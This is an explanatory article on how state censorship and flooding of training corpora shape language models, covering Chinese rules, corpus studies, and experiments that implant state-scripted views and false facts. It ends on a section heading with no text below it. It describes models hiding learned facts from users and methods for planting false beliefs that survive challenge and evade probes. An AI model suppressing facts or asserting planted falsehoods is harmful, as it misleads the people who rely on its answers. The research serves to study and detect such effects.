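# Censored training data: how it shapes what language models believe, and whether it can be detected

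## What censored training data is, and what it means for a model to believe something

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It learns nearly all of its factual knowledge from its training corpus, a collection of web pages, books, news articles and forum posts that can run to trillions of words. Curation is any deliberate choice by a state, a publisher or the model's developer about which texts enter the corpus. Most curation is apolitical, such as when developers remove spam, duplicates and broken pages. Censored training data is text shaped by a government's control over speech. The government may have had some texts removed, published others in bulk, or required developers to leave material out.

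Users have little chance of noticing censorship in a chatbot. Pan and Xu argue in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that missing information is harder to recognise there than on a blocked web page, because a chatbot usually still gives some reply. Much of the evidence concerns China, which censors on a large scale and builds some of the most capable models.

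### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs the corpus through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises the quantity

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

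which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this quantity refers to truth. The model does best by matching the proportions in its corpus.

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 passages about a disputed event, of which 900 give account A and 100 give account B. If nothing in the context favours either account, the best prediction gives A a probability of 90 percent. A censor who deletes 90 of the B passages raises that to 900 out of 910, or about 99 percent. A propaganda office that leaves B alone and publishes 8,100 more copies of A reaches the same ratio, 9,000 out of 9,100. In real models, context, language and the developer's removal of duplicates all shift the result. The two methods can also affect the model differently. It may never learn B from the ten passages left after the deletion. After the bulk publication it still has all 100,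 and may well reproduce B if a question calls for it.

Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse. Developers train it on example conversations, have people or other models rate its replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and facts from pretraining can remain in the weights even when they no longer appear in the model's answers.

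Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, and add the pages they find to the model's input. This doesn't change the weights, but the answer now depends on what the search engine returns.

### Where a state can act

A state can delete texts long before a developer collects training data, so the corpus never includes them. The Chinese government delegates most of this censorship to technology companies, which police their own platforms under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a regulator that can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu write that after decades of such censorship, information about protests and other collective action is largely absent from the Chinese text on which developers train models. Self-censorship also keeps texts out of the corpus, and it leaves even less evidence than deletion. A writer who expects trouble never writes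 the post, so no archive holds a deleted copy that a researcher could compare with the surviving text.

In flooding, a government publishes so much coordinated text that one account outnumbers the others. It does this mainly through state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or curates. Some outlets carry copies of this news without naming the source, so a developer who excludes the state's own websites will still collect some of it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) uses the term "institutional influence" for a government's power over how training data is produced. A government can have this power without dealing with any AI company, and its text can reach foreign models as well as domestic ones.

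Developers carry out other interventions themselves. Filtering removes texts or whole websites from the corpus before training, which changes what the model can learn. Suppression happens in post-training and stops the model from stating something it has learned, so it changes only what the model reports.

Some censorship happens outside the model. Pan and Xu found that certain prompts to Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot bring up a suggestion to change the topic, after which the earlier conversation disappears from the chat history. Such a block gives no evidence about what the model has learned, and neither does a censored answer based on live search results. Baidu's search engine is censored, and a chatbot that retrieves pages from such an engine could give a censored answer even if its developer had trained it on complete data.

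### The Chinese rules on training data and outputs

China has written both filtering and suppression into its regulations. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt research and in-house use. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbids content including incitement to overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information". Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data for pretraining and later training, and to take steps to increase the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

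Article 14 requires a provider who discovers illegal output to stop it, report it and correct the model through further training. If the model learned the content in pretraining, the provider must in effect train the model to suppress it. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

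The Measures set no numerical limits, but a national standard in force since 1 November 2025 does (GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Before collecting from a source, a provider must check a random sample of it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider must repeat the check on what it has collected. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an entire open dataset, so the rule removes text in large blocks. If 6 percent of a foreign news site's pages contain offending material, the provider must exclude the whole site. The provider must still filter whatever passes, using keywords, classifiers or manual checks.

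"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 types of risk, and a source can fail for reasons that few would call political censorship. Eight of the types count as violations of core socialist values, and these include pornography and the promotion of terrorism as well as subversion and separatism. The rest concern discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and the rights of other people.

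For outputs, the standard requires that at least 90 percent of sampled answers contain none of the listed risks. An appendix, marked "for reference", describes how to assess a service:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates;
- a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with monthly updates;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of 95 percent or more;
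- at least 500 questions that it should answer, with a refusal rate of 5 percent or less;
- a manual check of at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96 percent must be clean.

The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot comply by training its model to refuse everything that touches on Chinese politics, and needs acceptable answers to these questions. A corpus can meet the 96 percent threshold with up to 4 percent of the sampled items in breach, and a model may learn a forbidden fact from the prohibited material that remains.

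It is uncertain how closely companies follow these standards. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Bratislava, treats the appendix's thresholds as conditions for approval and counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 services and 46 apps in January and February 2026. But CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it unclear how far companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

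The CAC does report changes to training data. In a 2025 announcement that Pan and Xu quote, it said that the developer BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources". According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the CAC also said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training and output content. These are a regulator's accounts of its own campaigns, so they are good evidence of pressure on the companies but weaker evidence of what any corpus now contains.

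Newer rules apply the political requirement to the training data itself. Since 15 July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to use training data that complies with socialist core values, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules don't cover question-answering services or work assistants.

None of the output tests depends on how a company produces a model's answers, so a model can pass whether it never learned about a banned event or learned about it in detail and now refuses to discuss it.

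### What it means for a model to believe something

Telling those two models apart requires a working definition of belief. Here, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim and relies on it across wordings, languages and tasks, whether or not it has inner experience. For example, a model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia will say so when asked directly, in French as well as in English, and will also direct a traveller who wants to visit the federal parliament to Canberra. If a model produces the right sentence for only one exact wording, it has memorised a string of words.

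A model can assert a claim without relying on it in other tasks. For example, it might deny that a protest took place but correctly explain a law that the government passed in response to the protest. Such a model doesn't believe its denial. A model may also consistently give one account in Chinese and another in English, in which case it has no single belief on the point, only a stable claim within each language.

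The definition has a weakness. A developer could in principle train the same false answer into every wording, language and task. No test of behaviour would then distinguish the result from a falsehood the model learned in pretraining, though examining the model's internals might.

### Three conditions behind the same wrong answer

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact (absence), it may have learned a falsehood in its place (false belief), or it may have learned the fact and then been trained not to say it (suppression). Almost every other question about censored training data depends on telling these apart. Deleting material from the corpus tends to cause absence, and flooding the corpus with falsehoods tends to cause false belief, so a wrong answer is evidence about the corpus only if suppression is not the cause. Absence calls for more data. Under suppression,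 the model already has the information as latent knowledge, which it does not report when asked in the ordinary way. Methods for getting a model to report such knowledge are called elicitation, and they cannot recover a fact the model never learned.

The cause of a model's wrong answer can be hard to identify. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who called for political reform and an end to single-party rule, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. When Pan and Xu asked about him in Chinese, one Chinese model replied that he was "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology". They note that such answers can come from content filtering or from a model inventing details where it has little knowledge, and their study does not determine which.

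Further questions to the same model could help, and so could a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence) to read off a property such as truth. Each condition leads to different expectations:

| Condition | Rephrased question in Chinese | Question in English | Test of the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
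| Absence | A new invention each time: a physicist, then perhaps a singer. Indirect questions about the 2010 prize fail as well. | Wrong if the whole corpus lacked him, correct if its English part covered him. | Probes find no link between his name and the prize, prison or dissent. |
| False belief | The same answer, with details to match, such as a Japanese birthplace. | The same falsehood, unless the model learned it only in Chinese. | A truth probe classes "Liu was Japanese" as true. |
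| Suppression | Wrong or evasive replies to direct questions, but correct details in indirect tasks, such as listing Peace Prize winners. | Often correct, if post-training concentrated on Chinese. | Probes detect the correct facts while the output contradicts them. |

The English question is the weakest of these tests, since a correct reply is compatible with all three rows. Rephrasing the question better separates false belief from absence, because a learned falsehood should stay the same across phrasings, while an invented answer should vary. Tests of the internals bear most directly on suppression, but they need access to the weights, which an auditor with black-box access (outputs only) does not have. A probe may also find nothing because it is a poor probe. Suppression is sometimes visible without a probe, as in work by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara that CEIAS describes, where sensitive facts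 appeared in the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek but were missing from its final answer or altered there.

False belief looks like the least likely explanation for the reply about Liu. A model learns a falsehood mainly from texts that state it, and a propaganda office has little reason to publish that a Chinese dissident was Japanese. Flooding would more plausibly have taught the model to call him a criminal. Absence fits better, since language models often make up a biography for an unfamiliar name. Suppression is also possible, because post-training that penalises the true answer without supplying a substitute could push a model towards almost any other reply. The conditions can also combine. For instance, filtering might leave a few passages about Liu, which the model learns weakly and light post-training then displaces. If the same model, asked in Chinese who won the Peace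 Prize in 2010, gave the right name, that would rule out complete absence. However, models sometimes learn a link in only one direction, so the model might connect the prize to Liu but not Liu to the prize.

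## What censorship does to the text: studies of corpora and word associations

Researchers can study censorship in the text itself, before a model learns from it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since May 2015 and blocked it intermittently before that. Baidu Baike had about 16 million entries in 2019, roughly 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia.

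Baidu Baike reviews each edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names, while Chinese Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and allows anonymous editing. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders and the military, Baidu Baike accepts only government outlets as sources. It has no page on the June Fourth Incident, the army's suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on Wu'erkaixi, a student leader of those protests, the site returned an error. Researchers were nevertheless using Baidu Baike to train Chinese language models by 2021, perhaps because it is much larger than Chinese Wikipedia.

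### The association score

Yang and Roberts compared the encyclopedias using word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned by a program from which words occur near one another in a corpus. Each list defines an arrow, or vector, and words that appear in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

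The embeddings had 300 numbers per word, and another team had trained them on each encyclopedia separately with the same algorithm, Word2Vec. For a target word t, a set of positive words A and a set of negative words B, the association score is

s(t, A, B) = mean cosine between t and the words in A − mean cosine between t and the words in B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "democracy" in one corpus has a mean cosine similarity of 0.42 with the positive words and 0.18 with the negative words. Its score is 0.42 − 0.18 = 0.24. If the means in another corpus are 0.15 and 0.35, the score there is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, so the word has more negative associations in the second corpus.

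Raw scores from two sets of embeddings are not comparable, because each training run puts its words in a different space. If all the word vectors in one space point in roughly the same direction, the angles between them will be small whatever the words mean. Yang and Roberts therefore standardised each space by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation on each of the 300 dimensions. They also kept only words that occur in both vocabularies, which removed six target words.

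The researchers chose target words in ten categories. For most categories, three native Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word, such as "election". The researchers then collected the 50 words nearest to it in each encyclopedia's embeddings, and the native speakers removed those that didn't fit. For historical events and for people whom the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) denounces, the researchers used the names as target words.

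One of the two sets of positive and negative words follows the party's propaganda. Its 16 positive words, such as "stable" and "prosperous", match the propaganda's portrayal of China, and its 16 negative words, such as "turmoil" and "decline", match its portrayal of Western democracies. The other set comes from a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

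To compare a whole category, Yang and Roberts took the difference between its mean scores in the two corpora and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. If the gap of −0.44 in the invented example were the average for all the democracy words, and the standard deviation were 0.55, the effect size would be −0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

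### Results by category

Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to be less favourable than Wikipedia in the first five categories below and more favourable in the other five. Negative numbers mean Baidu Baike was less favourable. A dagger (†) marks an effect that would be unlikely to arise by chance (a p-value of 0.05 or less).

| Category | Propaganda words | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
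| Freedom | −0.62† | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50† | −0.56† |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33† |
| Collective action | −0.66† | −0.09 |
| People the CCP denounces | −0.91† | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70† | 0.68† |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73† |
| The CCP | 1.05† | 1.39† |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27† |
| People the CCP praises | 0.59† | 1.17† |

Eighteen of the 20 effects have the expected sign, and 14 are significant at about the 5 percent level. The largest effects are for the party and its leaders, although the CCP category contains only eight words. The results for freedom depend on which set of words the score uses. In Baidu Baike, "freedom" is no less pleasant a word in general, but it is closer to words for instability and decline. This is more consistent with the party's propaganda than with general hostility to the idea of freedom.

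The people whom the party denounces are the clearest exception. They have strongly negative associations with the propaganda words, but on the general words Baidu Baike is more favourable to them than Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about these people for the program to learn stable associations. Of 18 such people, two thirds had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. The category also mixes people whom the state treats differently. It includes the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, whom censors try to erase, and Jiang Qing, Mao's wife, whom the party condemns openly. Deletion would leave Liu with few associations, while official histories could give Jiang many hostile ones. The list of historical events similarly mixes the Long March, which the party celebrates, with the Great Leap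 Forward and June Fourth.

As a benchmark, Yang and Roberts repeated the comparison with embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. Of the 20 effects, 19 had the expected sign, and many were similar in size to those for Baidu Baike. On the propaganda words, for example, democracy scored −0.40 and the CCP 1.39. The similarity is only rough evidence of a common source, because the newspaper corpus starts in 1947 and includes decades of Mao-era language.

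### Effects on a headline classifier

Yang and Roberts also tested whether the embeddings would change the output of a program that uses them. They labelled about 5,000 general news headlines by hand as positive, negative or neutral, and trained classifiers to predict the labels from the average embedding of each headline's words. They tested the classifiers on about 12,600 headlines from Google News that contained their target words. The Baidu Baike and Wikipedia versions of each classifier differed only in their embeddings.

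The two versions were about equally accurate. With the best classifier, a small neural network, accuracy was 82.8 percent using Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 percent using Wikipedia's. But they made different mistakes, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human coders labelled it positive, as did a simpler classifier using Wikipedia's embeddings, but the same classifier using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it negative. Wikipedia's version made mistakes in the other direction, such as labelling as positive a headline that blamed "cancel culture" on freedom.

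The neural network, a better classifier, reduced most of these gaps. For headlines about freedom, the estimated gap between the two versions was 0.13 with the simplest method and 0.04 with the neural network. For elections it fell from 0.11 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap in favour of leaders the party praises stayed at 0.06 with all three methods. The two versions showed little or no reliable difference for social control, surveillance, the CCP or historical events, even though several of these had shown large effects in the embeddings, so an association in the word vectors doesn't always carry over to the task.

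The study also doesn't show that censorship caused the whole difference, because the two encyclopedias have different writers. *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), a study of an earlier block of Chinese Wikipedia, reports that 36.9 percent of the site's contributors were in Taiwan, 26.3 percent in Hong Kong and 20.9 percent in mainland China. People in Taiwan, who elect their government, might write about democracy more warmly than people on the mainland even if nobody censored either group. But the blocks are part of the reason so few mainlanders contribute, so the effects of authorship and censorship can't be cleanly separated. Yang and Roberts acknowledge this and treat Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike.

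These vectors show that a simple program learns different associations from the two corpora, but only testing a modern language model can show whether it asserts and relies on the matching claims. Word2Vec gives each word a single vector that blends all its uses. A large language model represents a word differently in each context, so it can learn both that the party calls Western democracy chaotic and that other people disagree. Word associations also don't distinguish endorsing a claim from rebutting it, since an article arguing that democracy leads to chaos and an article arguing against that view both put the two words close together. Later training can also change the model's answers.

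### State-scripted text in a web corpus

Both encyclopedias are also a tiny part of the text that developers train models on today. CulturaX is an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Only about 0.04 percent of its Chinese documents come from Chinese Wikipedia, and about 0.1 percent come from all of Baidu's sites. In the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX's roughly 189 million Chinese documents for state-coordinated media.

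The researchers started from two collections. One held 530,694 articles, printed in both party and commercial newspapers from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying "Xi Jinping Thought" that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the party's Publicity Department.

The matching method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scores how much two documents overlap. The score is again a cosine, this time between counts of sequences, and two documents match if they score 0.2 or more. Suppose a scripted article has 100 different sequences and a web page has 400, because the page also carries menus, advertisements and other stories. They match if they share at least 40 sequences, since 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs.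 One judged that 85.6 percent of the pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8 percent did.

Overall, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents matched, or about 3.1 million. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. A model's training data on Chinese politics can therefore contain a much higher share of state-coordinated text than its Chinese data as a whole.

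Most of these matches share only some passages with the state text, and many are pages that combine several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet is probably a more common cause of the matches than the direct collection of scripted news. If so, the state wrote less than 1.64 percent of the corpus. It may still have influenced more than that, because the two collections cover only part of the government's output and none of what censors removed.

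This result is about 12 times the share of documents that matched Wikipedia's text by the same method, which was 0.13 percent. The researchers report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because they identified the Wikipedia documents by web address instead of by matching text.

### Why filtering by source removes little of it

A developer who blocked government and news sites to exclude state-coordinated media would miss most of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched. They checked the documents' addresses against Chinese government domains and a list of 3,383 mainland news websites. Only 12.2 percent of the matches came from these sites, compared with 7.64 percent of all Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction.

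These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that such a filter would remove 7.64 percent of the Chinese corpus but leave almost 88 percent of the matched documents. The match rate would fall only from 1.64 to about 1.56 percent, and roughly 97 of every 100 documents removed would not have matched. A more complete list of sites would catch more, but a filter that compares the text itself looks more promising. However, it would also remove independent articles that quote official statements at length.

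Counts based only on web addresses can therefore miss a lot of state media text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora, which also derive from Common Crawl, for pages from known state media sites. They found that these sites supply 0.2 percent of Chinese pages and 1.0 percent of Russian pages. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the match rate in CulturaX, although the corpora and the definitions of state media also differ.

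The shares are much larger in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones. Li and colleagues also count editorially independent public broadcasters as state media, but state-controlled outlets account for nearly 60 percent of the state media pages in both languages, and so for about one in ten of all Uyghur pages.

State-controlled outlets can also gain share without publishing more. Their share of English pages from state media rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to publishers opting out of web crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, and those labels treat the US-government-funded Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels,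 the share rose from 33 to 82 percent. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so this change matters most for subjects that other sources rarely cover.

### An edited copy of Russian Wikipedia

In a Russian case, researchers can compare a state-compliant text with its original. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched the online encyclopedia Ruwiki in June 2023. It began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's editors then changed the copy to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) compares about 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the Wikipedia versions they were copied from. The two articles in each pair began as the same text, so separate authorship can't explain their differences, as it might for the two Chinese encyclopedias.

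Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 percent of the articles, and another 0.92 percent were unavailable. But the changed articles attracted 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and the editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles that concern both Russia and Ukraine.

Many of the edits are small. The article on Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, originally placed it in "Kherson region, Ukraine", but Ruwiki places it in the Kherson region of Russia. Another article said that a man was under international sanctions because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ruwiki deleted the reason but kept the mention of sanctions. Of the classified changes, 24.2 percent reassigned territory, 11.2 percent changed the terminology for the war and 8.2 percent altered descriptions of sanctions. Many of the others were routine, such as updated templates and labels on articles about medicines.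 The percentages are approximate because Trokhymovych and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into these groups and to check the sorting. The data also stop in September 2023 and leave out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch.

Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki. If a model were trained on Ruwiki alone, its training data would contain the altered claims within otherwise ordinary encyclopedia articles, not marked as edits. If a developer collected both Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia, software that removes near-duplicates might keep either version of an article.

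Russia also publishes far more state media in English than Ukraine does. For a case study, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements they extracted came from the Russian outlets. One Russian statement was that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one was that Russia "annexed" it. The comparison leaves out private news organisations, so it doesn't show the balance in an entire corpus.

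### The word blocklist of C4

Developers' filters can leave gaps in a corpus even when they have no political aim. An early example is C4, a 2019 English corpus used to train the language model T5. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list of "dirty" and "naughty" words. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without this filter and examined what it had removed.

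The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, probably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the sampled documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

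The losses also fell unevenly. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These figures depend on a dialect classifier trained on tweets, so they are less certain for longer web pages. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mention sexual orientation. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists on web text.

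A political keyword filter, which the Chinese standard on training data permits, has the same weakness. It removes any page that mentions a subject, whatever the page's position on it. A filter for the name of the 1989 protests would remove both an official condemnation of them and a participant's memoir. Keyword filtering alone is therefore more likely to leave a model without knowledge of an event than to give it the government's account.

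Other kinds of filter remove very different amounts. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several methods and found that classifiers for harmful content removed less than 1 percent of sentences, while filters that keep text resembling a reference collection removed 11.2 to 44.6 percent of the content. Newer filters can still be unfair to the same groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that filters and chatbot safeguards flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, and that human reviewers would have kept 88.5 percent of what the training filters flagged.

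A filter can remove a group's language without targeting its subject matter. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, measured how well a small model trained on another open corpus, Dolma, predicted sentences containing the slang, and compared the results with the scores Dolma's filters gave those sentences. The model did worse on sentences that the quality filter rated poorly, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. The result is a correlation in one small model, but it suggests that a filter meant to remove badly written text may have excluded the slang.

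## Experiments that add state-written or false text to training

Counts show that state-coordinated text is common in open corpora, but they don't measure what a model learns from it. Researchers can test that by training copies of one model on different texts and comparing the results. Training a large model from scratch for each comparison is very expensive, so in most of these experiments, researchers train an existing model a little further on the text they want to test.

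### Further pretraining on Chinese state news

In their third study, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an openly available model with 13 billion weights. Its original corpus contained very little Chinese text, and so almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The researchers trained three versions of it, each on a different Chinese corpus:

- scripted news, which newspapers had printed on a directive from the central government;
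- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, excluding pages that overlapped with state-coordinated text.

Each news corpus held 41,517 articles from 46 newspapers. The topic categories were broad, such as "business and finance", so the two corpora may not describe the same events.

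Each training example was an excerpt of at most 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. They trained with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. They then taught every copy to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and asked the same questions of the original Llama 2 with the same instruction training. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged which of each pair of answers was more favourable, so a rate of 50 percent would mean no difference.

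After further training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web text also raised the rate, but by less. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not just made the model more positive about everything.

The gap between the two kinds of news is the best evidence that scripting itself matters, since both come from newspapers under state control. The rise after training on web text is harder to interpret. The text comes partly from a censored internet, so it is not a neutral baseline. Llama 2's original training data also contained little Chinese, so further training on any Chinese text might change its answers.

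The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 examples give some idea of the size of the change. The original model and the version trained on web text both answered that China is an autocratic country. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

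The differences were smaller when the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair. All four versions answered that they are, at least to some extent. The unscripted-news version also listed several faults in the elections, such as that candidates need government approval. The web-text version wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party, so flattering errors do not always come from state media.

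The main result held up in several checks. The three corpora ranked in the same order when GPT-4o rated each answer separately, and repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions. However, the effect was weaker when the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese. Post-training in the language of the state text may therefore reduce that text's influence, even when the instructions are unrelated to politics.

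### Spillover between languages

Waight and colleagues also asked the scripted-news version the questions about China in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so training that changes how a model processes a character in Chinese text can also change how it processes that character in Japanese. English answers became more favourable too, though by less than Chinese ones.

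Someone using a model in Japanese could therefore get answers influenced by Chinese state media even if the Japanese part of the corpus contained no state media text. Given this pattern, researchers could also look for this influence in commercial models by asking them the same question in two languages.

### Why further pretraining is only an approximation

In this experiment, the model saw state-coordinated text last, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes it in with other text. Later examples tend to have more influence on the weights because each update can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The scripted articles also made up all the text in their stage of training, while state-coordinated text is only a small part of a corpus such as CulturaX.

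Both differences probably make the effect larger than it would be in a commercial model. But a commercial model is trained on far more state-coordinated text, and Waight and colleagues do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. The study shows that state-scripted text can cause favourable answers, but not how much of a commercial model's favourability comes from that text or whether a model relies on its new opinions in other tasks.

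### Implanting false facts

Experiments with invented facts test that reliance directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a false claim as true. For each false claim, they first described a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, totaling about 20 million tokens. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 and used the mixture to train Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained.

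They measured how deeply the model held the resulting belief in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without asking about it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to test whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembled those of true statements.

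The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Effect on behaviour | Strictest probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, though such claims often seemed plausible to the model beforehand | Missed every claim |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Took hold and usually survived challenge | Missed 3 of 5 |
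| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Took hold and usually survived challenge | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Took hold in some tasks but often failed under challenge | Detected |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the definition of belief used here, the model did not believe the law, because it did not rely on the law across tasks. The more plausible claims came much closer to beliefs. They affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as strongly as in English, although all the documents were in English. More time to reason didn't help the model reject them. Qwen3-32B, a model built for extended reasoning, switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning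 in 10 percent of cases or fewer.

Slocum and colleagues found full transfer between languages, whereas Waight and colleagues found uneven spillover. One possible reason is that Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and trained it in its strongest language. Facts may also transfer more easily than favourable opinions, but neither study tests this.

False statements in state media about recent or obscure events are more like the plausible claims than like a new law of gravity. A state that publishes the first account of an event may have an advantage, because the corpus does not yet contain a contrary one. A claim that contradicts a large body of existing text should be harder to implant, unless that text has been deleted.

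### Whether probes can identify an implanted belief

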